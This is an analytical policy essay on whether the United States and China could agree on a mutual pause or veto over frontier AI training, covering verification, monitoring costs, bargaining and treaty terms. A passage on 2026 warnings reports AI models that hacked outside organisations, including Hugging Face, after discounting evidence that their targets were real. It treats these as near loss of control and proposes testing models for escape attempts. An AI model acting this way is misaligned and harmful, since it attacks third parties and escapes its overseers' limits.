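Gan estimates that time in *Agreements Have a Clock*, which models a verified pause between a leader and a follower. The follower progresses through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge that the leader developed first. Diffusion is fast when the gap is wide, because there is a lot to copy, and slows as the gap closes.

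A leader that stops therefore stays ahead for longer than its lead suggests. Suppose the gap is 100 points and the follower at first gains 16.6 points a month, 13.2 from diffusion and 3.4 from its own research. Closing the gap takes 12 months, rather than the six it would take at that initial speed, because diffusion slows as the gap shrinks. When the gap is 50 points, diffusion adds only 6.6 points a month, and near the end almost all of the follower's gains come from its own research.

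The six and 12 months are inputs to the model, taken from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. In August 2026 it put the American lead at four to eight months and guessed that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan worked backwards to find how much diffusion would make the two figures consistent. In the full model, where AI speeds up research, diffusion would have to account for 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured this share, and it depends heavily on the assumed lead. In a simpler version of the model, a four-month lead implies 94 per cent and an eight-month lead 58 per cent.

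### When monitoring costs too much

In Gan's model, both countries agree to stop improving their AI, but either can secretly continue. Each gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 from an open race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds, but only 1.0 if its rival catches it in time and restarts its own programme. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32 per cent, because the expected result is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as when both comply.

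The agreement can hold, however, only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs each country no more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing. That monitoring costs 0.86 if there are 12 months to catch a cheating follower. It costs twice as much if there are six, so neither country would sign. Each country breaks even at 6.89 months.

The available time shrinks even if both countries obey the agreement, because they keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later has more compute and closes the same gap faster.

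| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 1.5 |

Cooperation can last until month 18.9. If monitoring cost half as much, it would last until month 31.8, close to the end of the three-year pause that Gan assumes. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could never start. A government that needed two months to restart its programme after discovering a breach could rely on the agreement only until month 10.9. If both countries also promised to do the same safety research, and could check that promise, cooperation would last until month 25.5, still short of the five years that Plan A's pause is supposed to last.

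Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring to illustrate the argument, and writes that no evidence guides some of these values, so the dates are not forecasts. The more useful result is that a leader can have less time to respond even if its visible lead stays the same.

More evenly matched countries have less time from the start. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader and relies on its own research catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than either side would pay. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could at least begin.

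China could cause this problem with less compute than the United States has. Gan's follower does only as much research of its own as 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would support. The AI Futures Project assumes that China has a tenth of American compute before Plan A. If China used that tenth as efficiently as the United States uses its own compute, Gan's results imply that China would catch up in 7.6 to 9.1 months and that an agreement would last 2.5 to 8 months. The main example may therefore be too optimistic about the United States and China.

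Gan's analysis may also be too pessimistic because it assumes that the leader loses its strategic position as soon as the follower pulls ahead. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day and gets no response for three years still reaches the final milestone after the leader, because it has nobody to copy once it is ahead. If only the first country to reach that milestone gains a decisive advantage, the leader could tolerate much slower detection of cheating.

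The model also assumes that a leader can respond to cheating by restarting its own training. Under a veto built into chips, the leader might be unable to restart, because a follower training on hidden chips could switch off the leader's chips. Unless the agreement released a state from the veto after a proven violation, a shrinking lead would make the veto more dangerous to the leader than an ordinary pause.

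### Widen the lead first, or bargain now?

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) recommends extending the American lead to between 12 and 24 months by closing loopholes in chip controls and stopping Chinese companies from distilling American models. Anthropic argues that a close race would push companies to release models without careful testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. It also expects talks with China to go best when the United States is far ahead.

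In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire puts China about eight months behind and argues that Beijing treats safety talks as a way to catch up because it still thinks it can. Tighter controls, in McGuire's view, could extend the lead to 18 or 24 months. If Beijing then saw American AI as a serious threat, it would want an agreement that placed even modest limits on the United States, and it would comply for fear that superior American AI would detect cheating.

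Gan's model gives this strategy some support. Halving the rate of diffusion raises the follower's catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, and cutting the speed of the follower's research by a quarter raises it to 13.5. Both calculations start from the same six-month lead, so they leave out any later growth in the lead. But a stronger leader may give the follower more reason to cheat. If the leader could expect 60 per cent of the control after an open race, instead of half, cooperation would last only until month 2.9, because an agreement that preserved the balance of power would offer the follower less.

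China may also refuse to sign if it is that far behind. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that Beijing will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. Even if McGuire is right and China would sign, the United States would be offering only modest limits on its AI, far less than a veto. A larger lead could therefore make a mutual veto less likely even as it improves the chances of some agreement.

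Washington also has to keep the lead long enough to use it. The United States postponed limits on multiple-warhead missiles while it was ahead, and the Soviet Union caught up within a few years. American chip policy has been inconsistent. FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) describes Trump's decision to let Nvidia and other companies sell high-end chips to China in return for 25 per cent of the revenue.

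Slowing down while improving security, rather than racing, could leave the United States with a larger lead when it mattered most. The AI Futures Project points out that American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined government, so China might steal a superhuman AI soon after an American company built it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also wants to slow development without giving up the American lead. Amodei lists coordination with authoritarian governments as the third step, after outside evaluators and coordination among companies in democracies, but doesn't insist on that order.

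China Books Review's *Before parity*, written a month before the May 2026 summit, gives the opposite advice. It assumes that China will catch up and argues that the United States should set terms while it still has something to offer. Under its proposal, other countries would get time to strengthen their defences when a new model was far enough beyond the existing ones. China would promise the same restraint if one of its models pulled ahead. The United States could also let selected Chinese companies have their software tested with Mythos, under strict controls. The essay warns that the further behind China thinks it is, the more reason it has to sabotage American AI. McGuire does not discuss this risk of widening the lead.

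China's promise is the weak point because Beijing would benefit now and would have to show restraint only after taking the lead, when it would have the same reasons to refuse that Washington has today. The essay also concedes that, if nuclear history is any guide, credible talks on control will have to wait until China has comparable capabilities. In Gan's model, there may by then be too little time to respond to cheating.

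IFP, an American think tank, suggests a middle course in which the two governments would use their existing dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid AI progress and prepare ways of verifying compliance. This seems sensible whichever side is right about timing. Easier monitoring would make an agreement last longer if the United States kept its lead, and it might make one possible if the lead disappeared.

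### If China took the lead

If China moved ahead, the two countries would probably swap positions on the veto. Most of the training runs subject to it would be Chinese, so the United States could block them while it caught up, and China would be asked to give up its lead.

If the American lead shrank, American officials would probably want some way to slow China down. In June, Bessent said the biggest American risk in AI was China getting ahead, according to *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026). In September he said that if China pulled away, "then nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race*, 2026). In May he had told CNBC that the two countries would not be having the same discussions if China had such a large lead. He may have meant that China would see less need to talk, as one would expect of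 the country in the lead.

If China took the lead, the two countries might not completely swap positions on a mutual veto. The United States could still have more chips than China and might prefer to race in the hope of regaining the lead. Americans who doubt that China would keep an agreement would have even more to fear from a stronger China that cheated. The legal obstacles to letting Beijing stop an American training run would also remain.

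By the time Washington wanted a veto, China would have little reason to grant one, so the United States might accept one now as insurance. To use invented numbers, suppose the veto leaves the United States 30 points worse off if it stays ahead and 30 points better off if it falls behind. It should accept if it thinks the chance of falling behind is above 50 per cent. If falling behind is so bad that the veto would then leave it 90 points better off, it should accept at any chance above 25 per cent. An official who dreads a Chinese lead could therefore still reject the veto because they think such a lead is unlikely. So far, the administration has responded to the danger by trying to protect the American lead. An essay in Foreign Affairs (2025) had already argued that the days of absolute American dominance were over and considered how to make the best of second place.

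The two countries could also lead in different areas. Anthropic thinks China might make up for weaker models by deploying them faster in its economy and security services. A veto on frontier training would then restrain only the American advantage, so Washington could reasonably refuse it even if the two countries were level overall.

### Signs that the balance is changing

The most direct sign would be a change in how long Chinese models take to match American ones. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the delay at several months or more, but this doesn't show how much of China's progress comes from diffusion. If American companies stopped distillation and Chinese models still kept pace, China's own research would have to be stronger than Gan assumes, and a pause would give the United States less time. Public models may also become a poorer guide to China's progress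 because, according to Anthropic, Chinese laboratories are starting to keep their best models proprietary.

Chip production changes more slowly and is harder to hide. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent as much in 2027. If that is right, the hardware gap is growing. A rising percentage would be a warning for Washington, but an earlier warning would be Chinese success in mass-producing high-bandwidth memory or in building the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips.

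Production figures leave out the chips that Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent abroad, so each country's share of the world's compute also matters. Anthropic cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened its controls. But national shares can hide how much compute a single project has. In *Why America Wins*, an older scenario from the AI Futures Project, China has 15 per cent of the world's advanced compute, with two-thirds of that in one national project. At the time, OpenAI had between 5 and 10 per cent. China could therefore catch up or take the lead while the United States had five times as much compute in total. An order from Beijing to pool several companies' chips could be a more urgent warning than a small change in national shares.

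## Would greater fear of AI change the answer?

Greater fear of AI would make the United States more likely to accept a mutual veto if both governments feared losing control of AI, but it would give the United States another reason to refuse if each mainly feared the other's AI. Warnings about AI multiplied in 2026, and some of them led Washington to talk to Beijing. But Washington responded to the most dangerous discoveries by tightening its own control over American models, and it never proposed joint limits on training.

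### Fear on one side

Roussel and colleagues assume that losing control would be equally bad for both states, but they use a separate formula for each state's decision, so it is easy to try a different value for each. Suppose the leader has a 70 per cent chance of winning and the winner takes everything. Suppose also that the leader thinks losing control would be six times as bad as a safe win would be good, while the follower thinks it would be only twice as bad.

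This leader pauses whatever the follower does. The follower would pause only if it estimated the cost at more than 2.6. It doesn't, so it races, and the leader's chance of winning falls from 70 to 34 per cent. If the follower shared the leader's view of the cost, both would pause.

Stopping the follower would raise the leader's expected value from −0.25 to 0.70, so the leader would badly want a way to do it. But the follower has no reason to agree if it expects the leader to pause regardless. It values racing against a paused leader at 0.36 and a pause by both at 0.30. It would sign only if it thought the leader might otherwise race, because it values a race between the two at −0.05. A leader that is obviously going to stop therefore has little bargaining power.

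Fear on the follower's side alone doesn't help either, because the leader decides by its own estimate of the risk.

### Fear of AI and fear of the rival

Officials may fear that an AI will escape human control, which could hurt both countries whichever one built it, or that an AI will obey the rival government, which would hurt only their own country. The obvious defence against the second danger is to build a better AI first. A single event can increase both fears.

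In Roussel and colleagues' model, fear of the rival's victory appears as a larger winner's advantage. Take the same 70 per cent leader, but suppose both governments put the harm from losing control at 2 and expect the loser of the race to keep 30 per cent of the benefit of a safe win. The follower is willing to pause if the leader does, because its threshold for pausing is a harm of only about 1.5. Then a new AI system shows how powerful the technology has become. Both governments raise their estimate of the harm to 2.5, but they also now expect the loser to keep nothing. That raises the follower's threshold to 2.6, so it races, and the leader does too, even though both governments fear losing control more than before.

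GCSP's July commentary *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) argued that the major powers were starting to worry about the same four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI that its operators cannot reliably control. It called the last the most debated and the hardest to define.

This agreement supports a veto less than it seems to. The other three dangers mostly involve people misusing AI, and a government can reduce misuse by restricting who gets a model while still training better ones. The Center for American Progress also cites the researcher Zilan Qian's finding that Chinese experts and officials use "loss of control" in many senses.

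### The warnings of 2026 and Washington's response

In April, Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations, so they could secure their software, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. The US government responded by agreeing to talks with China in May, but from June it also restricted American models on its own, using export controls and secret licensing. The Center for American Progress says the administration had a clear bias against regulation but had been "mugged by reality".

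In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their internal models had hacked other organisations. OpenAI's model had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to the Center, both companies paused training their new models, then largely restarted it after strengthening their safeguards.

These incidents are probably the closest thing so far to a real loss of control, but a milder reading is possible. Anthropic's September assessment of four of its own cases found that the models were taking cybersecurity tests and had been told that everything was simulated, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their targets were real.

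By early September, state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, but it was unclear whether the federal government was too. Washington did raise AI attacks with Beijing. The Center cites a Reuters report that American officials had floated asking laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information. The two governments agreed on their incident channel later that month. In this case, alarm did lead Washington to cooperate with China, but only on exchanging information.

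The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked for much more. By September more than 1,300 people at leading AI companies had signed it. They warned of "a real risk" that AI capabilities would soon outrun anyone's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to back international efforts to pace automated AI development, in which AI systems help to build their successors, but did not say how the pacing should work. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter, but it seems not to have persuaded the administration, judging by Bessent's remark that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't.

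The most public warnings came in September. Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", as ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026) reported. Within days, Dario Amodei called on the leading American companies to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the idea.

Trump rejected the CEOs' call for a slowdown two days later, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). He told reporters that the United States was "leading by a lot" and that "whoever wins AI wins". He said he wasn't downplaying the risks, although NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that he called the dire warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces". The next day he posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and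 that only China was happy about what he called a conspiracy against AI and data centres. Vice President Vance said the administration was concerned about AI, but that companies begging the government to regulate them felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse".

Vance's suspicion shows why a company's warning may not persuade anyone in power. American officials suspect that the laboratories want regulation for their own purposes, and Chinese officials suspect that the laboratories want to contain China. Both governments therefore have a reason to ignore a warning even if it is correct.

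Although the United States refused to slow down, Bessent said that same week that it was open to discussing "shared risks" with China. His statement, quoted in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (Curi and Caputo, 2026), began by saying that the United States remained the leader in AI. The resulting dialogue came "without a commitment to slow AI development", according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

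Fear of China's AI has had a much stronger effect on what officials say. At an event hosted by Breitbart in September, Bessent said there would be "no day after tomorrow" if Beijing won the race, according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). The catastrophe he described is losing to China, and slowing down would make that more likely.

The latest alarm came on 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

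The American government had briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, but neither Washington nor the companies appear to have mentioned briefing Beijing. This is unsurprising, since a new way to break encryption is most useful to a country whose rivals don't know about it. Washington was alarmed enough to ask for a pause, but it wanted one it could control and keep secret.

### What Americans tell pollsters

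Most Americans say they are worried about AI. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73 per cent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports on a Politico poll conducted in the same month with more than 2,000 adults. About two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance of advanced AI destroying humanity, and 17 per cent were "almost certain" that it could.

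AP-NORC, a survey centre, asked 2,140 adults on 24–28 September about the pace of AI development in the United States. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent thought it was too fast, as did 54 per cent of Republicans. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points.

It is harder to say how much the events of 2026 changed people's minds. Roussel and colleagues cite a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction. Quinnipiac's 73 per cent is much higher, but more people would agree with its wording anyway, because "potentially threaten" is a weaker phrase than "cause". Quinnipiac also found that 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March, before any of the year's main warnings.

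People's willingness to slow AI development depends on the possible downsides the pollster mentions. Three publications report poll questions that mention foreign competition: *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025), *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Change Research, 2026) and *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026).

| Poll | What people were asked to weigh | Result |
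|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025, registered voters (Balara) | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 careful, 2 in 10 rapid |
| Change Research, April 2026, voters | Stricter rules, even if the United States might lose its lead | Majority for stricter rules |
| Politico, September 2026, over 2,000 adults (Goddard) | Slowing down to reduce the risk to humanity, and potentially falling behind | Split |
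| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026, adults | Four options for the pace of AI companies, including stopping until safety can be evaluated | 30% stop, 47% slow down |

The Change Research and Politico results are somewhat inconsistent, possibly because "stricter rules" sounds like less of a sacrifice than "slow down", even when both questions mention the American lead. None of these questions is about whether China should be able to stop an American company. Many people who want a slowdown might object to letting a Chinese official decide when it ends.

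Many Americans also disagree with their government about who is ahead. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 36 per cent of the 3,488 adults surveyed on 22–28 June thought China was more advanced in developing AI, while 12 per cent thought the United States was. A voter who believes China leads could see a mutual veto as a way to hold China back. In the same survey, 43 per cent said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader, with 54 per cent among Republicans and 34 per cent among Democrats.

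So far, worry about AI has put little pressure on politicians. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters expect extinction but don't treat it as a priority, as Jain (2026) points out in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. AP-NORC found in September that 67 per cent of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Trump has still not changed his mind about a slowdown.

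### Does understanding the danger lead to agreement?

The AI Futures Project expects politics to change once the stakes are clear. In its scenario, as Mowshowitz describes it, AI is the dominant issue in the 2028 presidential election, the candidates offer bold plans, and the winner carries one out in 2029. The group also expects the Chinese Communist Party to take superintelligence more seriously as the evidence grows.

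Friedman calls the view that greater fear of AI would bring agreement an "awakening" theory of politics, because it attributes disagreement to a lack of information. Chinese leaders might fully understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI of their own to stronger AI developed with foreigners, if the joint project exposed their research, constrained their military and weakened the Party's control. A shared danger also doesn't settle the hardest questions, such as who keeps the lead and who decides when a model is too powerful. Friedman makes the argument about China, but it applies at least as well to an American president who values the American lead.

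The events of 2026 partly support both sides. Mowshowitz notes that the government's response to Mythos would have sounded fantastical a few months earlier, so it would be unwise to assume that Washington can't change course quickly. But each time Washington took sudden, forceful action, it acted alone, which fits Friedman's view better.

An alarmed president would also have options other than a deal. The AI Futures Project itself describes a Plan B, in which the United States sabotages foreign AI projects to buy time, and a Plan C, in which it uses its lead time to work on safety. Someone who feared both superintelligence and China might prefer Plan B to a deal. Mowshowitz mentions a critic who thinks Plan A underrates how many Americans see foreign authoritarianism as the real existential threat.

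Friedman adds that fear does not give a government new abilities. Plan A requires the United States to direct private industry much as China does, and China to become as open to auditors as the United States, within about three years. The fear would also have to last. Friedman cites the project's own estimate of a roughly 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years.

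However, enough fear could outweigh a government's preference for independence. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a government that considers losing control bad enough will pause even if its rival races. Friedman is persuasive about governments as worried as today's, but says less about governments that expect to lose everything. The dispute is partly about whether governments could become that worried before a disaster. Mowshowitz quotes Timothy B. Lee, a sceptic of Plan A, who describes "an epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful and those who don't. If Lee is right, the stakes may never seem clear to everyone at the same time.

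### What would be a better test?

Garekar (2026) judges in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that global cooperation is unlikely before major incidents occur. But an incident might also drive the United States and China further apart. If a Chinese model shut down an American hospital, Washington could suspect an attack even if Beijing called it an accident.

The most informative event would be a loss of control that both governments could verify and neither could blame on the other. The July incidents don't qualify because they happened at American companies, and Chinese officials could conclude that American laboratories are careless. Still, Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls the Hugging Face attack "by far the most visceral evidence" so far of what losing control could look like. The Center for American Progress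 wanted American officials to brief their Chinese counterparts on it and answer questions. A briefing would help, but Chinese officials would still have to rely on an American account of what happened inside an American company.

A failure that each government could reproduce on its own computers would be more convincing. Many Chinese models have downloadable weights, so scientists in both countries could run the same one and see whether it tried to escape their control. If a closed American model then behaved the same way, neither government could easily blame the problem on the other's bad engineering.

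Washington's response to such a failure would be better evidence of whether it would accept a veto than anything that happened in 2026. If it offered to limit American training in return for the same limit on China, Friedman's argument would look much weaker. If it classified the results and told American companies to carry on under closer supervision, even a danger that both governments recognised would not have been enough to make it accept a veto.

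## Could the terms be changed so that both sides accept?

Possibly, but the terms Washington seems most likely to accept would let China delay American training rather than block it, so they would restrain both countries much less than a full veto.

Friedman describes a dilemma for any large bargain. Plan A attracts China by offering it American algorithms and time to catch up, but those concessions are the most likely to make Washington refuse. A deal that kept a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like "technologically enforced containment". Better verification doesn't solve this, because checking whether a country is keeping an agreement doesn't give it a reason to want one.

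Friedman is persuasive about the two extremes, but both sides may accept terms between them. Aarne and Petrie's model allows a rough test. In the earlier example with a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, racing was worth 1.08 to the leader and 0.27 to the follower, while an equal agreement was worth 1 to each. The leader therefore needs at least 0.08 more to sign, and the follower could give up as much as 0.73 and do no worse than in a race.

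A deal is possible whenever racing is worth less than 2 to the two sides combined. At a 10 per cent risk, winning must therefore be worth less than about 2.2. If it is worth 3, the leader needs another 1.16 and the follower can give up only 0.46, so no terms would satisfy both. The calculation also assumes that one state can transfer value to the other as easily as money, which is often untrue of a lead in AI.

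### Payments in both directions

Aarne and Petrie don't say which concessions the follower might make, but China has plenty to offer outside AI. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* lists rare earths, batteries and electrical transformers among the goods China leads in producing. A guaranteed supply of these would be valuable to a country building data centres, and China could offer it without loosening the limits on training.

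China could stop the shipments in a week, but the United States could not quickly recover a lost lead, so Washington would want to be free to resume training as soon as the shipments stopped. China could also accept more inspections than the United States does. That would ease American fears of cheating but conflict with Beijing's demand for equal rules.

China could also be compensated for terms that kept it behind. Friedman includes conditional relief from export controls among the steps worth taking. But Anthropic considers chips the most important ingredient in developing AI, so selling China more of them would shrink the lead the terms were supposed to protect. A sale is also hard to reverse. Renting China computing power in foreign data centres would be easier to stop, though Beijing has been wary of depending on hardware that Washington controls.

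Aarne and Petrie describe another possibility, sharing finished models instead of chips. The leader would send a model to secure chips in the follower's data centres. The follower could use it privately but could not copy its weights or remove its safeguards, and the leader could not take it back. The leader might charge a market price. This would give China many of the benefits of better AI without showing it how to train a model. However, China could still train its own models on the shared model's answers, and the chips would have to keep the weights and safeguards secure.

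### Unequal limits

The two countries could agree on a ratio of compute, as the naval powers did with battleships in 1922. According to Aarne and Petrie, a limit on total data-centre compute would need only good tracking of the chip supply, not special hardware in each chip.

A ratio is easy to adjust. Negotiators could choose something between the present ten to one and near equality, or let the ratio narrow on a schedule. Astral Codex Ten estimates that a tenfold advantage gives a lead of one to two years. If that is right and the lead depends on the logarithm of the ratio, a four-to-one advantage would give about 7 to 14 months and a two-to-one advantage about 4 to 7. China would have to accept second place in writing, at least for a while.

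A ratio would restrain AI itself much less than it restrained hardware. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues cite an estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, one chip could do the work of 27 after three years. Aarne and Petrie add that a country with more chips could run more AI research assistants and improve its algorithms faster. An unequal limit might therefore let the leader pull further ahead, which would please Washington but not Beijing.

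### A power to delay

Suppose instead that either country could delay the other's frontier training for a fixed number of months, after which the training could go ahead. The table is based on the earlier example, in which the leader starts at 100 and the follower at 70, and assumes that the follower uses its full allowed delay in the first year. The last column uses Gan's model, in which each extra month of safety research lowers the monthly risk of catastrophe at a given capability by about 8 per cent.

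| Total delay | Leader after a year | Follower after a year | Gap | Reduction in monthly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 95 | 25 | None |
| 3 months | 115 | 95 | 20 | 23% |
| 6 months | 110 | 95 | 15 | 40% |
| 12 months | 100 | 95 | 5 | 64% |

A six-month delay reduces the leader's lead by 10 points, half as much as a year-long block. It also gives the follower much less bargaining power. When the follower could block a run worth 100, it could demand 50 in exchange for its consent. If it could only delay the run, and the delay would reduce the run's value to 85, the two sides would be bargaining over 15, and an even split would give the follower 7.5.

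The reductions in risk depend on Gan's assumed numbers and on safety research continuing during the delay. An agreement could require both countries to do that research. This requirement would probably be the least burdensome addition for the leader. In Gan's model, it makes cooperation last longer because it increases the value of staying in the agreement and reduces the temptation to cheat. By itself, it wouldn't slow either country's training.

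The agreement would also have to limit the total delay in a year. Otherwise China could object to the same run again when the first delay expired, or to ten runs in succession, which would amount to a veto.

Chips would also need a suitable fallback for when their permission expires. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a chip could revert to a basic set of rules that allows most ordinary uses but not frontier research, so a hospital could keep using its AI while a laboratory waited. They expect this to be very hard to build into early versions of the technology.

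Scher and colleagues' draft treaty contains a similar time limit on emergency powers. The head of its technical body could tighten the limits on training at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless an Executive Council approved it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, and either could refuse approval. If they disagreed, the emergency restriction would therefore end, whereas under a mutual veto training would stay stopped.

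### The right to leave

Finke recommends that an agreement limiting the computation used in training last five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limit safely. If the parties couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or terminate it. A party could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice.

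The four-month notice period is based on how long it takes to build a data centre. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that has bought enough chips for a training run at the limit and has started building a data centre to house them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a party that gave notice when construction began could resume training by the time the building was ready. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 international agreements. New START required three months' notice and the original START treaty six, while the Paris climate agreement requires a year.

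Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of catching up, and cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. The treaty is weak support because it also let its members leave, with two years' notice after an initial period of about 14 years.

The right to leave may matter more to the leader as protection against its rival. If the United States could withdraw for any reason with four months' notice, a Chinese refusal could hold up an American training run for only about four months. Finke's clause is narrower, and the two governments might disagree about whether a refusal was an extraordinary event. Finke also assumes that neither side can switch off the other's AI. If the veto were built into chips, withdrawal would end it only if the chips kept working without the rival's permission after the notice expired.

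China would have less reason to sign if the United States could leave whenever it disliked a Chinese decision. A fixed end date has a drawback for both countries, because companies that expect the limit to lapse can spend the final months preparing to race.

### Waiting for a trigger

The veto could stay inactive until a model showed an agreed dangerous ability or a serious accident occurred. The leader could train freely until then, but it would probably reach the trigger first. If the trigger in the example is set at 120, the leader reaches it after a year, when the follower is at 95. If the veto then covers only runs beyond 120, the follower catches up a year later. If all large runs stop, the leader stays 25 points ahead. A trigger therefore delays the leader's loss, but prevents it only if both countries have to stop.

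The trigger for a veto would also be difficult to define. Aarne and Petrie think that limits on measured capability would preserve the balance of power better than limits on computation, but capability limits would require tests that a determined cheat couldn't fool. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. Inspectors could test a half-trained model, but by then some of the danger might already exist.

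An accident would be easier to recognise, but Finke warns that someone who wanted to keep limits in place could cause incidents on purpose. A follower that wanted to activate its veto would have the same motive. Finke cites a database that counted 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. A trigger based on the number of incidents would therefore go off almost immediately. The agreement would have to specify how serious an incident must be and who decides what caused it.

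### Who settles disputes?

Plan A leaves disputes over dangerous research to bargaining between the American and Chinese leaders. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that agreements are supposed to leave fewer things to raw power, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system does for trade. The essay suggests that Plan A lacks such a procedure because one that suited one government would tend to be unacceptable to the other. Neither would want to give a third country the deciding vote.

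An author from the AI Futures Project replied that the group had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better procedure. The author thought case-by-case bargaining, combined with open research and the threat of a shutdown, would still be better than the present situation.

The critic answered that the lack of a procedure would discourage governments from signing, because they would trade an uncertain danger from AI for a definite one from their main rival. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts may disagree about whether a training run is dangerous, so each government would suspect that the other might use the shutdown for unrelated reasons. China might benefit from shutting everything down if its economy relied less on AI chips.

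The critic has the stronger argument here. A joint panel could help, but with one American vote and one Chinese vote, the most important rule would be what happens after a tie. If a tie lets the training run go ahead, China has no veto, but if a tie stops the run, China has a full veto and Friedman's dilemma returns. The two sides could compromise by having a tie delay the run for a few months.

A larger panel would create other problems. Aarne and Petrie warn that other members could vote together against a state without enough votes to block them, for example by slowing the type of chip it used or forcing it to share technology. Major states would therefore demand a veto anyway. Finke considers a council of AI safety experts but notes that it might be more or less cautious than the governments, or less concerned about unemployment.

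Both governments might more readily let a panel settle narrow factual questions, such as whether a training run exceeded an agreed size. Politicians would still make the hardest decisions, but they would have fewer facts to argue about.

### Insurance against collapse

If the deal failed, Plan A's stored chips would not restore the old ten-to-one ratio unless both countries destroyed the compute they had built since it began. Even if every chip from before the deal were stored, those chips would be only about 1 per cent of the world's compute by 2033 and 0.01 per cent by 2040.

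Forethought points out that governments would have to destroy chip factories and robots too, or the country that broke the deal could quickly rebuild. Governments might well refuse to do this, so an American president might place little value on this insurance. China would lose most of its gains in hardware if the deal collapsed.

Forethought leans towards a different approach, in which the two countries would stop building chip factories and adding compute but let software improve slowly. Its main reason is that if the deal failed, less hardware would be available for a sudden burst of AI progress. The approach would also keep the American advantage in compute. But software is more likely to leak to secret projects, and the resulting models might be harder to understand. China would also have to accept a freeze on compute, where its disadvantage is easiest to measure, so the approach comes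 close to the containment that Friedman expects Beijing to reject.

### Would a fixed limit be easier to accept?

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty bans any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. They put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, above that limit, at roughly 4 × 10^24. The ban applies to a run even if neither government objects to it.

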